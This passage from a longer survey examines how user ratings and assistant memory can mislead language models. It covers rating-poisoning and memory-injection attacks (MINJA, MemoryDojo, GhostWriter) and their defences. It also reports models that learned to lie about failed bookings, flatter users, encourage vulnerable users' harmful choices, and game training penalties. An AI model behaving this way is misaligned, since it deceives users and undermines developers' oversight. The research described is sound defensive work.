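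Developers still select training data by user. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a training method that keeps only users with at least three conversations. It drops those with more than 100, who are often automated programs, and has a language model pick out the users who give meaningful feedback. These rules are meant to improve data quality, not to stop trolls, and a patient troll could satisfy all of them.

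In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise their answers with and without a user's feedback. The feedback helped the models fix the problems it pointed out, but when a model could fix a problem only because of the feedback, AI judges often preferred the answer that was still wrong. An AI model used to choose the good lessons would also reject some of the most useful things that helpers teach if it had the same bias.

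## User ratings that retrain a shared model

Many people who would never write a chatbot a correction will click a thumbs-up or report spam, which takes a second. A company with millions of users can collect enough of these clicks to retrain the model they all share. But a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user checked the answer, liked its tone or wanted to mislead the system.

### What a spam report changes

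Spam filters learned from users' clicks long before chatbots did. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) describes how Gmail used these clicks. When someone clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam", Gmail updated its statistics on how much spam came from the sender's domain and IP address. It turned these statistics into a reputation score and treated all mail from senders with very low scores as spam. One person's click could therefore help hide a sender's mail from other users. Scores sometimes changed very quickly, which makes this a form of live learning. Google also used the reports to train a program that produced new filtering rules.

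Missing reports can also leave a spam filter with mislabeled training data. Users send reports only when the filter has made a mistake, and many never send any. If 40% of recipients report a new kind of spam and Google counts every unreported message as good mail, 60% of its examples of that spam have the wrong label, even though no user reported anything incorrectly. Taylor and colleagues used rules of thumb to choose training messages that were less likely to be mislabeled in this way.

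### Poisoning a filter with correctly labelled mail

An attacker can mislead a spam filter even when users label every message correctly. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested this on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in good mail. The attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. When recipients rightly mark it as spam, the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam.

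Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 good ones, and the word "warranty" appeared in one spam message and 20 good ones. The word's basic score is about 0.05, where 0 means good mail and 1 means spam. The attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word. It has now appeared in 102 spam messages and 20 good ones, so its score rises to about 0.83. Because most words appear in only a small share of messages, about a hundred attack messages can outweigh thousands of others.

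When the attack made up 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of good mail. Nelson and colleagues thought most users would then gain nothing from the filter. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

An attacker can also target a single message. A company that wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid could send the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. With 300 such messages added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time.

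Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which tests how each message would affect the filter before allowing it into the training data. It trains one copy of the filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares their mistakes on 50 other messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the new message if it makes the filter clearly worse. In a small test, each attack message full of dictionary words caused an average of at least 6.8 extra mistakes on good mail, while no ordinary spam message averaged more than 4.4. The defence therefore rejected all of the attack messages and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

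The method could not detect the attack on the rival's bid. That attack affects a message that hasn't arrived yet, so the 50 test messages may show no change. The same limit applies to any system that accepts lessons based on their measured effect. The shop from earlier could reject the 14-day rule this way only if its test questions included one about returns. The method also trains the filter ten times for every message it checks, which is quick for a program that counts words but impractical for a language model with millions of ratings.

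### Attempts to skew Gmail's filter

Spammers have also tried to poison Gmail's filter. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through. Bursztein, who worked on the problem at Google, doesn't say how many accounts took part or whether any attempt succeeded.

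Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. Either measure stops one busy account from dominating the training data, but gives attackers a reason to open more accounts. Taylor and colleagues had already seen spammers create thousands of Gmail accounts, with people solving the puzzles meant to keep out automated programs.

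An operator can also keep a fixed set of well-chosen examples that every new version must classify correctly. Like the defence for SpamBayes, this check misses damage to anything outside the set. Bursztein therefore suggests also running the old and new versions on the same live traffic and comparing their decisions. This can reveal changes nobody thought to test for, although someone still has to judge whether they are improvements.

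People also use feedback to attack honest contributors. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings to lower its ranking in app stores. Bursztein advises operators not to penalise anyone based on user reports alone.

### How a heart becomes a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks to train a language model. Users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can click a heart to show they love a reply, and about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart.

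The researchers collected a million replies, along with the preceding conversations, and recorded which replies had hearts. They used this data to train a reward model, a program that scores replies, to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart. Then they had the chatbot write four replies to each prompt, picked the one that scored highest and adjusted the chatbot's weights to make replies like it more likely. They did the same with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, using different prompts.

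The reward model can score replies that no user has seen, so one person's heart can influence how the chatbot answers other people. Because hearts are so rare, the researchers selected replies so that 10% of the training examples had one. This gave each heart about 110 times as much weight, relative to a reply without one, as it would have had in a random sample.

In a trial with real users, the version trained hardest to earn hearts received 28% more of them than the version that ignored them, or about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Replies containing the word "bye" rose from about 720 to 2,800 per 100,000. Users often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model gave high scores to farewells, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. The average helpfulness score of this version also fell by 16%. A milder version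 received 9.7% more hearts and scored 4% lower on helpfulness.

Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. It can happen even when users give hearts honestly. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so it could reward an appealing but false reply. They kept adversarial users' ratings in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to limit the harm.

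### Whether one user can plant a fact

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user's ratings could teach a language model something false. An ordinary user, who can't write the model's replies, can still get it to produce a false statement some of the time, give that statement a thumbs-up whenever it appears, and give the correct reply a thumbs-down.

The researchers combined 200 ratings that imitated such a user with 1,800 from an ordinary public dataset. They used these ratings to train Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, without a reward model. The training method directly makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely.

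One of the false claims was that an invented animal called a wag lives in African jungles. The model chose this claim over the correct answer in 5% of multiple-choice tests before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the user had obtained the false replies. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so an operator who relied on that test would not have noticed a problem.

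The effect was much weaker when the researchers asked what a wag was without offering two possible answers. In sets of up to 5,000 ratings, the model went back to its original answer even when 40% of the ratings were malicious. With 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. No single user of a popular chatbot could supply half its ratings, and people who ask about an animal don't usually offer two answers. The multiple-choice results therefore exaggerate how easily one user could plant a new fact.

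Malicious ratings taught the model bad habits more easily than new facts. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were malicious, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily strengthen something a model already does than teach it that an unknown animal exists.

Adding honest ratings did little to offset the malicious ones. In multiple-choice tests about false financial news, the model picked the false headline 34% of the time before training and 73% after training on 100 malicious ratings and 10,000 honest ones. The honest ratings were mostly about other subjects, so they did little to contradict the false headline. This is the gap in the malicious-noise limit noted earlier, because an attacker who targets one subject has to outweigh only the honest ratings on that subject.

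A cap on ratings per user would make this attack harder, but the researchers did not test one or attack a real product. They checked that GPT-5 could produce the false statements, but they trained only small models with about seven billion weights. With another common training method, the model chose the false claim about the wag in only about 11% of multiple-choice tests. The experiment is good evidence that ratings can change more than a model's tone, but weak evidence that one person could do this to a commercial chatbot.

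### Learning which users to mislead

Users can also unintentionally teach a model to deceive them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and usually rates the model badly for admitting it. After a few rounds of training, the model often told users that the failed booking had gone through.

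In another setting, users confided in the model as they would in a therapist, and some wanted approval for something harmful, such as taking drugs. The researchers set the share of users who rewarded such approval at only 2%. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

Training can produce this result because users want different responses. Suppose two of 100 users are pleased by encouragement and annoyed by sensible advice, while the other 98 react the opposite way. The model can please all 100 only by encouraging the two and giving the rest sensible advice. The conversations contained clues about which users were in the smaller group, such as signs that a user depended heavily on the chatbot.

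A developer who tested this model with typical users would find nothing wrong. The model scored the same as before training on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). The damage is hidden, much like abuse that appears only after a trigger word, although no troll chose the trigger in this case.

Williams and colleagues tried two defences. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might wrongly conclude the problem was gone. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of their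 trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

No real person gave these ratings, and the researchers had written the vulnerable users to be gullible. The model still learned to target these users when the researchers stopped describing them as gullible, and larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, also learned harmful behaviour. These experiments did not measure how often real users would reward such behaviour. Meta's later trial with hearts involved real people, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Some users in these conversations may be vulnerable, but Han and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot treated them differently.

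### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

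ChatGPT's training combines several rewards, for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety, and the relative weights its developer chooses for them affect which replies it favours. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a poor business plan. The main reward gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while a reward based on user ratings gives them 5 and 9. If the ratings count a quarter as much as the main reward, the honest reply scores higher, by 9.25 to 8.25. If they count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 15 to 13.

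OpenAI's explanation is similar. It believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy under control. User ratings probably added to the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. It is unclear how much of the flattery the ratings caused, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. There is no suggestion that trolls were involved, and millions of people can produce a model that is bad for them just by honestly rewarding replies they enjoy.

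Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which measure a model's performance without live users. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. This was weak evidence that the update was safe, because the test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well to it.

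The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. This reduced the harm quickly without retraining the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not have to identify which ratings had caused the problem or attempt machine unlearning, because it still had a recent version without the problem. The rollback also removed any improvements in the update, and it couldn't undo decisions users had already made on the model's advice.

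OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates before release, and to block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B results were good. These commitments, made a week after the failure, do not show that the new process works. The last one most directly addresses what went wrong, since people had noticed a problem that the measurements did not show.

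### Which products retrain from live use

Developers have described the process in detail for only a few products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta retrained the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Cursor has described the training cycle for its coding model, Composer, more briefly.

| Product | What it learned from | How often | Checks before general release |
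|---|---|---|---|
| Composer, 2026 | Users' responses to its work | As often as every five hours | Automated tests, including Cursor's own coding benchmark |
| Meta's AI characters, 2024–25 | Conversations that paid workers had judged, and some user reactions | Eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025 | Automated tests, attempts by testers to cause harm, and week-long A/B tests |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Several rewards, including user ratings in the April 2025 update | Five major updates in about a year | Offline and safety tests, expert trials and small A/B tests |

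Meta relied mainly on paid workers because its researchers found user reactions unreliable even after heavy filtering. The researchers predicted whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but used these predictions only to help choose training examples. They also capped each character at 3% of the conversations so that one popular character couldn't dominate the data. The cap didn't limit how much data one user could supply, since a user could talk to many characters.

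For version 12 of Meta's chatbot, the reward model scored the new replies higher than the old ones on 70.7% of prompts from users, above the normal range of 50–65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In the A/B test, a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that they had trained the chatbot too hard on a reward model that no longer scored its replies reliably. They have since treated any result above 65% as suspicious. The A/B test revealed this failure because users lost interest, but it might not have revealed flattery, which users could have enjoyed.

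Composer also learned two unexpected ways to avoid penalties in training. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid request to run a command or read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later, Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

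Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk when a model learns from live use, but is also harder to hide because users who need working code will complain. In an A/B test, an updated version of the coding model Composer received 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and users kept slightly more of its edits. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) makes a related argument about a video recommendation system, where training on users' actual behaviour increased time spent in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for training on a reward model's predictions. The difference is very small, and time spent in an app is a poor measure of whether the app is good for people.

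Jackson and colleagues' argument is strongest when users can see the failure. A programmer will probably notice if code doesn't run, but a traveller can't see that a booking tool has failed, and someone who enjoys being flattered has no reason to complain. Even programmers may approve code that lacks a security check, because it still runs, and the mistake then causes trouble months later.

Other companies' statements are too general to show that ratings retrain a model. GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that "developer feedback" has driven improvements to the models behind Copilot, its coding assistant. That could mean automatic training on users' reactions, or engineers reading complaints and deciding what to change. GitHub has separately described using language models to remove unclear training examples. Cognition, which makes the coding tool Windsurf, says that feedback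 from live use directly drives its training. But in one example it gives, engineers interpreted the feedback before the model learned from it. They realised that the model lacked tools for navigating a program, built them and retrained the model.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, though it has not announced a release. Separate versions could keep one company's bad habits from reaching another's programmers. But each version would learn from far fewer people, so one careless or malicious employee would have more influence over it.

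## Tests of AI assistants with long-term memory

An assistant with long-term memory can learn something in one conversation and use it in the next without any change to its model weights. User ratings, by contrast, affect a shared model only after a company retrains it.

An assistant with long-term memory first selects information from a session to keep. In some products the model that talks to the user does this, and in others a separate program reads the conversation afterwards. Either one usually rewrites what the user said as a short note and stores it. When the user returns, the system typically searches for notes similar in meaning to the new request and gives them to the model with the request. The model uses the notes as context but usually can't see the conversation they came from.

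Rewriting a saved note can drop the user's doubt, as it did with the shop's 14-day rule. Suppose a user types, "I think the office cat's name is Biscuit," when it is Crumpet. The assistant might save "The user claims the office cat's name is Biscuit, but isn't sure," and later shorten this to "Office cat: Biscuit." A month later the user asks for a birthday card for the cat, and the assistant addresses it to Biscuit.

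### What rewriting removes

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on a casual remark that a colleague named Alice had become an administrator. Both products turned all five phrasings of the remark into flat statements of fact, while a simpler store that kept each message word for word did not.

Kwon then tested which of the lost words mattered. An AI agent had to decide whether to grant requests from Alice, who was allowed only to view files. Its memory wrongly described her as an administrator. When the memory presented this as fact, all five models tested wrongly granted 81% of requests. Adding "a user states" lowered the rate to 47% on Claude Haiku 4.5 but barely changed it on the other four models. With "a user thinks", none of the models wrongly granted any requests. The 81% depends on which requests Kwon included, so the comparison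 between wordings is more informative than the figure.

So in the office cat case, keeping "isn't sure" would probably have helped more than keeping "the user claims". But some expressions of doubt also work badly. For example, four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like a plain statement.

A true remark can cause the same problem when it goes out of date. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but lost the role in a conversation the assistant never saw. The agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction came up in the same session, both products updated the note and the agent wrongly granted no requests. These tests were small (16 requests per product in this case) and used invented scenarios, so they illustrate how the failure happens but can't be used to estimate its frequency.

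The format of a note affects whether a model preserves the uncertainty in it. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), Kwon had models compress eight notes into 25 words, a deliberately tight limit. When the uncertainty was in brackets, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the claim as plain fact 28% of the time. When it was on its own labelled line, such as "Certainty: rumor", the rate fell to 11%. Making the bracketed remark longer did not help. About half the time, the model dropped the claim altogether, which loses a memory but doesn't mislead anyone.

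Rewriting a message can also hide abuse from a filter. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes a toxic message that was summarized in apparently harmless terms. The summary passed a toxicity check, but agents that read it still produced hostile replies.

### Three ways for a wrong note to get in

A user may teach an assistant a wrong fact about their own life, such as their cat's name or the day their rent is due. If several people share an assistant's memory, an error that one of them teaches it can reach the others. A document, web page or email that the assistant reads may also contain text written to make it save a false note.

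Much recent testing concerns notes that outside content has planted in an assistant's memory. These are not user-taught errors, but they pass through the same storage and retrieval as a user's own lessons, so tests of them show how long a bad note can last and whether it spreads to other notes.

### Misunderstanding one's own user

An assistant can learn a bad habit from a user who never says anything false. Suppose a user asks the assistant to add a dentist's appointment and says, "Just do it, you don't need to ask me." If the assistant saves "The user doesn't want to confirm actions", it may later send an email or delete a file without asking.

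Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, tested this kind of overgeneralisation with OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory in text files. They generated everyday 24-turn conversations, made versions with one planted instruction, and scored how far the agent's updates to its files weakened its need for permission, widened its use of tools or let it skip safety checks. With GPT-5.4 as the agent's model, the ordinary conversations scored 5.5 on average and the versions with a planted instruction scored between 5.0 and 6.0, so the instruction added little to the risk from ordinary conversation. However, the score measures what the agent wrote down, and a risky note may never lead to a risky action.

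Errors about a user's own affairs may also be harder for a model to detect than errors about the world. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, which tested 20 models, found that models corrected planted facts when these contradicted what they had already learned. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France has some grounds for doubting a note that says Lyon, but it has no earlier information to check a note about the office cat's name against.

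Models also seem to rely too heavily on their notes. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested agents whose memories already contained harmful notes and found that most of them rarely examined stored information as carefully as new material from outside. Claude Opus 4.6 was a clear exception.

### When one user's lesson reaches another

When users share an agent's memory, a lesson that is correct for one user can cause an error for another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions about hospital records. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent answers correctly and stores the exchange. Another user asks the same question but means the calendar year. The agent applies the stored definition and answers two instead of zero.

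The researchers wrote 34 lessons of this kind, each reasonable for the person who gave it but wrong for someone else. They paired the lessons with related tasks from later users, choosing only tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, could do correctly without the lesson. The contamination rate is the share of those later attempts in which the stored lesson changed the result. It was 60% and 71% on two hospital databases and 57% in a simulated Slack workspace.

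These figures show that an agent often can't tell a personal convention from a general rule. They don't mean that most users of a shared assistant get wrong answers, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks that each lesson might affect. On one of the hospital databases, nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers, which a user would have no obvious reason to question. On the other, the agent gave no answer in 41% of the failures, so those users could tell that something had gone wrong.

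The researchers also tried cleaning each exchange before storing it. A language model removed personal definitions and preferences, and stored nothing if it couldn't separate them from the useful content. In the Slack workspace, contamination fell from 57% to 6%. On the hospital databases, it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the agent also stored the code it had written for the earlier user. If that user had asked for costs to be rounded to whole numbers, the cleaning removed the request but left the rounding in the code, which the agent then copied for the next user.

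### An ordinary user who means harm

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that a malicious user could exploit an agent's shared memory. Their attack, MINJA, requires no direct access to the memory. The attacker only asks the agent questions, as any user can, and the agent stores its own misled reasoning as an example for later use. In one test, the attacker tried to make the agent look up the wrong patient's records when another user asked about a particular patient.

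Dong and colleagues tested a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions left a bad record in memory. When other users later asked about the targeted patient, drug, product or term, 76.8% of the answers followed the attacker's reasoning. Performance on other questions fell by less than 2% on average for the medical and shopping agents, so ordinary tests would probably not have revealed the attack.

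The memories in these tests started nearly empty, which helped the attacker. On one hospital database, the later effect fell from 69% to 31% as the number of ordinary questions mixed in with the attack rose from 25 to 100. On the other database and in the shop, it stayed above 80%. Whether the other records in a large memory crowd out a bad one therefore depends on how closely they match the next user's question.

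MINJA also depends on users sharing a memory. Dong and colleagues give ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone" as an example of sharing, but that setting concerns training and doesn't let one person's assistant retrieve another person's notes. Giving each user a separate memory blocks the attack unless the attacker takes over somebody's account. Separate memories may not be enough if agents share anything else. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which some agents with harmful goals passed them on through shared files after the researchers had switched off the agents' memory.

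### MemoryDojo and the spread from note to note

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests that follows one planted instruction through a long series of tasks. It has 155 such series, built from office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. In the main experiment, the agent reads the planted text once, in the result of a tool it uses during the first task, and the attacker does nothing more. The memory system updates its notes after each task and retrieves whatever seems relevant before the next.

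The researchers compared five systems that organise memory differently. A-MEM links notes to one another, Graphiti stores relations between people and things, and Mem0 extracts separate facts. Letta keeps its memory in layers, including a core that is always in the model's context, and Memora links facts to the episodes they came from.

MemoryDojo measures insertion as the share of runs in which the memory held at least part of the planted instruction after the first task, even if reworded. Retrieval is the share of later tasks for which the system brought back any of the instruction. The later effect is the share of those tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, and a run counts as affected if this happened at least once. Spread is measured only on tasks for which some of the instruction came back, as the share in which it came at least partly from notes other than the ones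 that first stored it. The table gives the results for series of tasks that stayed within one kind of work, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model.

| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Later tasks affected | Runs affected | Spread to other notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% | 18% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% | 23% |
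| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% | 38% |

How often a memory system stores a planted instruction is a poor predictor of the eventual harm. Graphiti stored the planted instruction about as often as A-MEM did, but retrieved it for far fewer tasks. In one run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had kept the instruction word for word in its record of the session, but its search returned only short facts about relations, which did not include the instruction. Even when a system retrieved the instruction, the agent followed it at most about a quarter of the time.

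The planted instruction can spread because the system saves new notes from the agent's own work. If the agent follows the instruction while paying a bill, the record of that payment may contain the instruction too, and the system may save it as another note. The researchers left retrieved notes out of each session's record, so the system could not simply save its old notes again. Deleting the original note would not remove the newer ones, which are derived entries. Several notes that agree may also make the instruction look like an established rule, although they all come from the same text.

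When the researchers tailored the planted text to each memory system, it affected between 9% and 46% of later tasks, and the spread to other notes rose to between 37% and 63%. A determined attacker could therefore exceed the lower figures in the table.

In longer series that mixed all four kinds of work, the effect faded with four of the systems. With Letta, it stayed at about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks after the instruction was planted, probably because the instruction had entered the core memory, which is always part of the model's input. But when the researchers first filled the memories with about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta's agent never followed the instruction later. Memora's agent followed it in only 5% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of the runs. A test on an empty memory can therefore be a poor guide to which system will be safest after months of use.

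### False memories about the user

In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues planted false notes about the user, such as an invented preference for a brand, in an assistant's memory. The assistant read a document containing the planted text in one conversation, and the researchers looked for an effect in another conversation without the document. They call this sleeper memory poisoning because the note has no effect until a relevant request arrives.

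The table shows how often each model saved a false note when it controlled its own memory. The last column gives the share of agent tasks on a related subject in which the model acted on the note once the system had retrieved it.

| Model | Saved a note about preferences, beliefs or manner | Saved a note meant to change its actions | Acted on a retrieved note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
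| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused to save notes meant to change its actions, but it followed most of those that reached its memory. The product around a model also affects the results. When a separate program decided what to remember, GPT-5.5's rate in the first column fell from 99.8% to 75%.

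A false note can mislead a user only if the system saves it, retrieves it and uses it. All three steps occurred in 41% to 74% of cases, depending on the model, when later conversations were on a related subject, and in 3% to 66% of cases for related agent tasks. For unrelated requests, the rate never exceeded 5%, mainly because the system seldom retrieved the note.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (July 2026) tested personal assistants that handle email and calendars. They gave five memory agents a simulated working week to remember, then sent each a misleading email or calendar invitation, an attack they call GhostWriter. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash or Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the agents stored the false information about 98% of the time, and it changed what they did about 60% of the time.

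The least vulnerable agent, ExpeL, stores its memories as examples of past work, so it is less likely to treat them as facts. GPT-5.4-mini recognised 85% of the planted texts that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. A filter that looks for commands would likewise accept a plain statement such as "Office cat: Biscuit."

GhostWriter's 60% and the 8% to 21% in MemoryDojo's main table measure different things. GhostWriter tested each false note with the kind of request it was meant to affect, while MemoryDojo counted every later task, including many to which the planted instruction hardly applied. A user's risk depends on how often they make a matching request, which neither study measured.

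### Deciding what to save and what to use

One defence is to tell the assistant not to save notes solely because of instructions in a document. Pulipaka and colleagues used software to refine such an instruction, and the share of false preferences and similar notes that GPT-5.5 saved fell from 99.8% to 1.2%. It rose to 15% against an attack adapted to the defence. For Kimi K2.6, the share fell from 95% to 6%, then rose to 65% against the adapted attack. The instruction interfered little with ordinary use, since the models still saved what users directly asked them to remember.

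Torres and colleagues tested AM-Sentry, a defence that scores each possible note before saving it. In its strictest form, a language model gives the note seven scores between 0 and 1. One is for how much harm the note could do, and a bad result there means rejection. Otherwise AM-Sentry calculates

final score = 0.6 × (average of sensitivity and source trust) + 0.4 × (average of four other checks)

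and rejects anything below 0.4. The four other checks ask whether the note contradicts existing memories, gives instructions, can be verified and is likely to be useful. A second model then looks for signs that the planted text has misled the first.

The user gets 1.0 for source trust, and a note that touches nothing sensitive gets 1.0 for sensitivity. "Office cat: Biscuit" would therefore score at least 0.6, even if it failed all four other checks. An honest supplier's first email about a change of bank details might get 0 for both source trust and sensitivity, and would need a perfect score on every other check to pass. This scoring makes sense against outside attackers, but it gives almost no protection from a mistaken user, and it can reject information the user needs.

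The strictest form admitted about 15% of the planted notes on average with the three stronger models, but 77% with Llama. AM-Sentry can also screen notes at retrieval, dropping those that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With both checks, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on the stronger models and about 20% on Llama. The attackers did not know about the defence, and attackers who do may succeed more often.

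The loss of useful memory was small on average. With most models, the strictest settings lowered one memory agent's answer-quality score by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell further with Llama because it also blocked many legitimate notes. A small average loss can still be serious, since forgetting one changed deadline may matter more than forgetting ten lunch preferences.

Other checks have larger drawbacks. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any request that might be risky. On one hospital database, it flagged 123 of 135 malicious requests but also 34 of 50 ordinary ones. With the shopping agent, it flagged no ordinary requests but only 53 of 135 malicious ones. Xu, Du and colleagues built StateGuard, which reviews changes to an agent's memory after each conversation and undoes those it classifies as dangerous. It brought their measure of harm close to zero, but they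 acknowledge that it also wrongly undid many changes.

Telling the agent to distrust a note can make the memory useless. In Kwon's access tests, an instruction not to rely on the note stopped nearly all wrong decisions, but the agent still referred every decision to someone else when the note was correct. Labeling the note "unverified" was less disruptive, but some models ignored the label.

Kwon had more success telling the memory product to preserve any doubt the speaker had expressed. This reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10% without making the agent hesitate over statements that users had made confidently. Giving the agent a reliable staff directory to check worked better still. The three models tested this way used the directory to reject the false note and continued to grant legitimate requests. This approach requires a second source that is correct, like the shop's written returns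 policy.

None of these defences requires the user to confirm a note before the assistant saves it. Confirmation could expose an invented preference, because people know which brands they like. It would not catch the error in the cat's name, because the user who made the mistake would be the one confirming it. It also would not have protected the later users of the hospital agent, because the user who defined "last year" as the past 12 months would have correctly confirmed that meaning. Frequent confirmation requests might also lead people to approve notes without reading them.

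### How often this happens outside the laboratory

There is some evidence that people are trying to plant memories in real assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a report on links designed to plant recommendations in assistants' memory. Pulipaka and colleagues cite it as a sign that such attacks are practical. A company could use these links to make an assistant keep recommending its products, and the user may never find out why it does. But the links are evidence only of attempts, and even a saved recommendation may never come up again.

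Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25, so the weakness exists in products that people use. Because these attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory, the figures don't show how likely a new one would be to work. The researchers also checked only whether the assistants saved the notes, not whether anyone was later harmed.

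Even less is known about how often users teach their own assistants something false. Someone who notices an error, such as the wrong name on a cat's birthday card, will probably just correct it, and few people would report it to the company. A company could roughly estimate the error rate by asking a random sample of users to check their saved notes, but like the judges of Open Mind Common Sense, these users would miss any mistake they believed themselves.

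## Tracing and removing an error and what was built on it

Deleting "Returns: 14 days" from the shop assistant's memory doesn't change the guide the assistant wrote from that entry, copies in other systems, or model weights the entry has already influenced.

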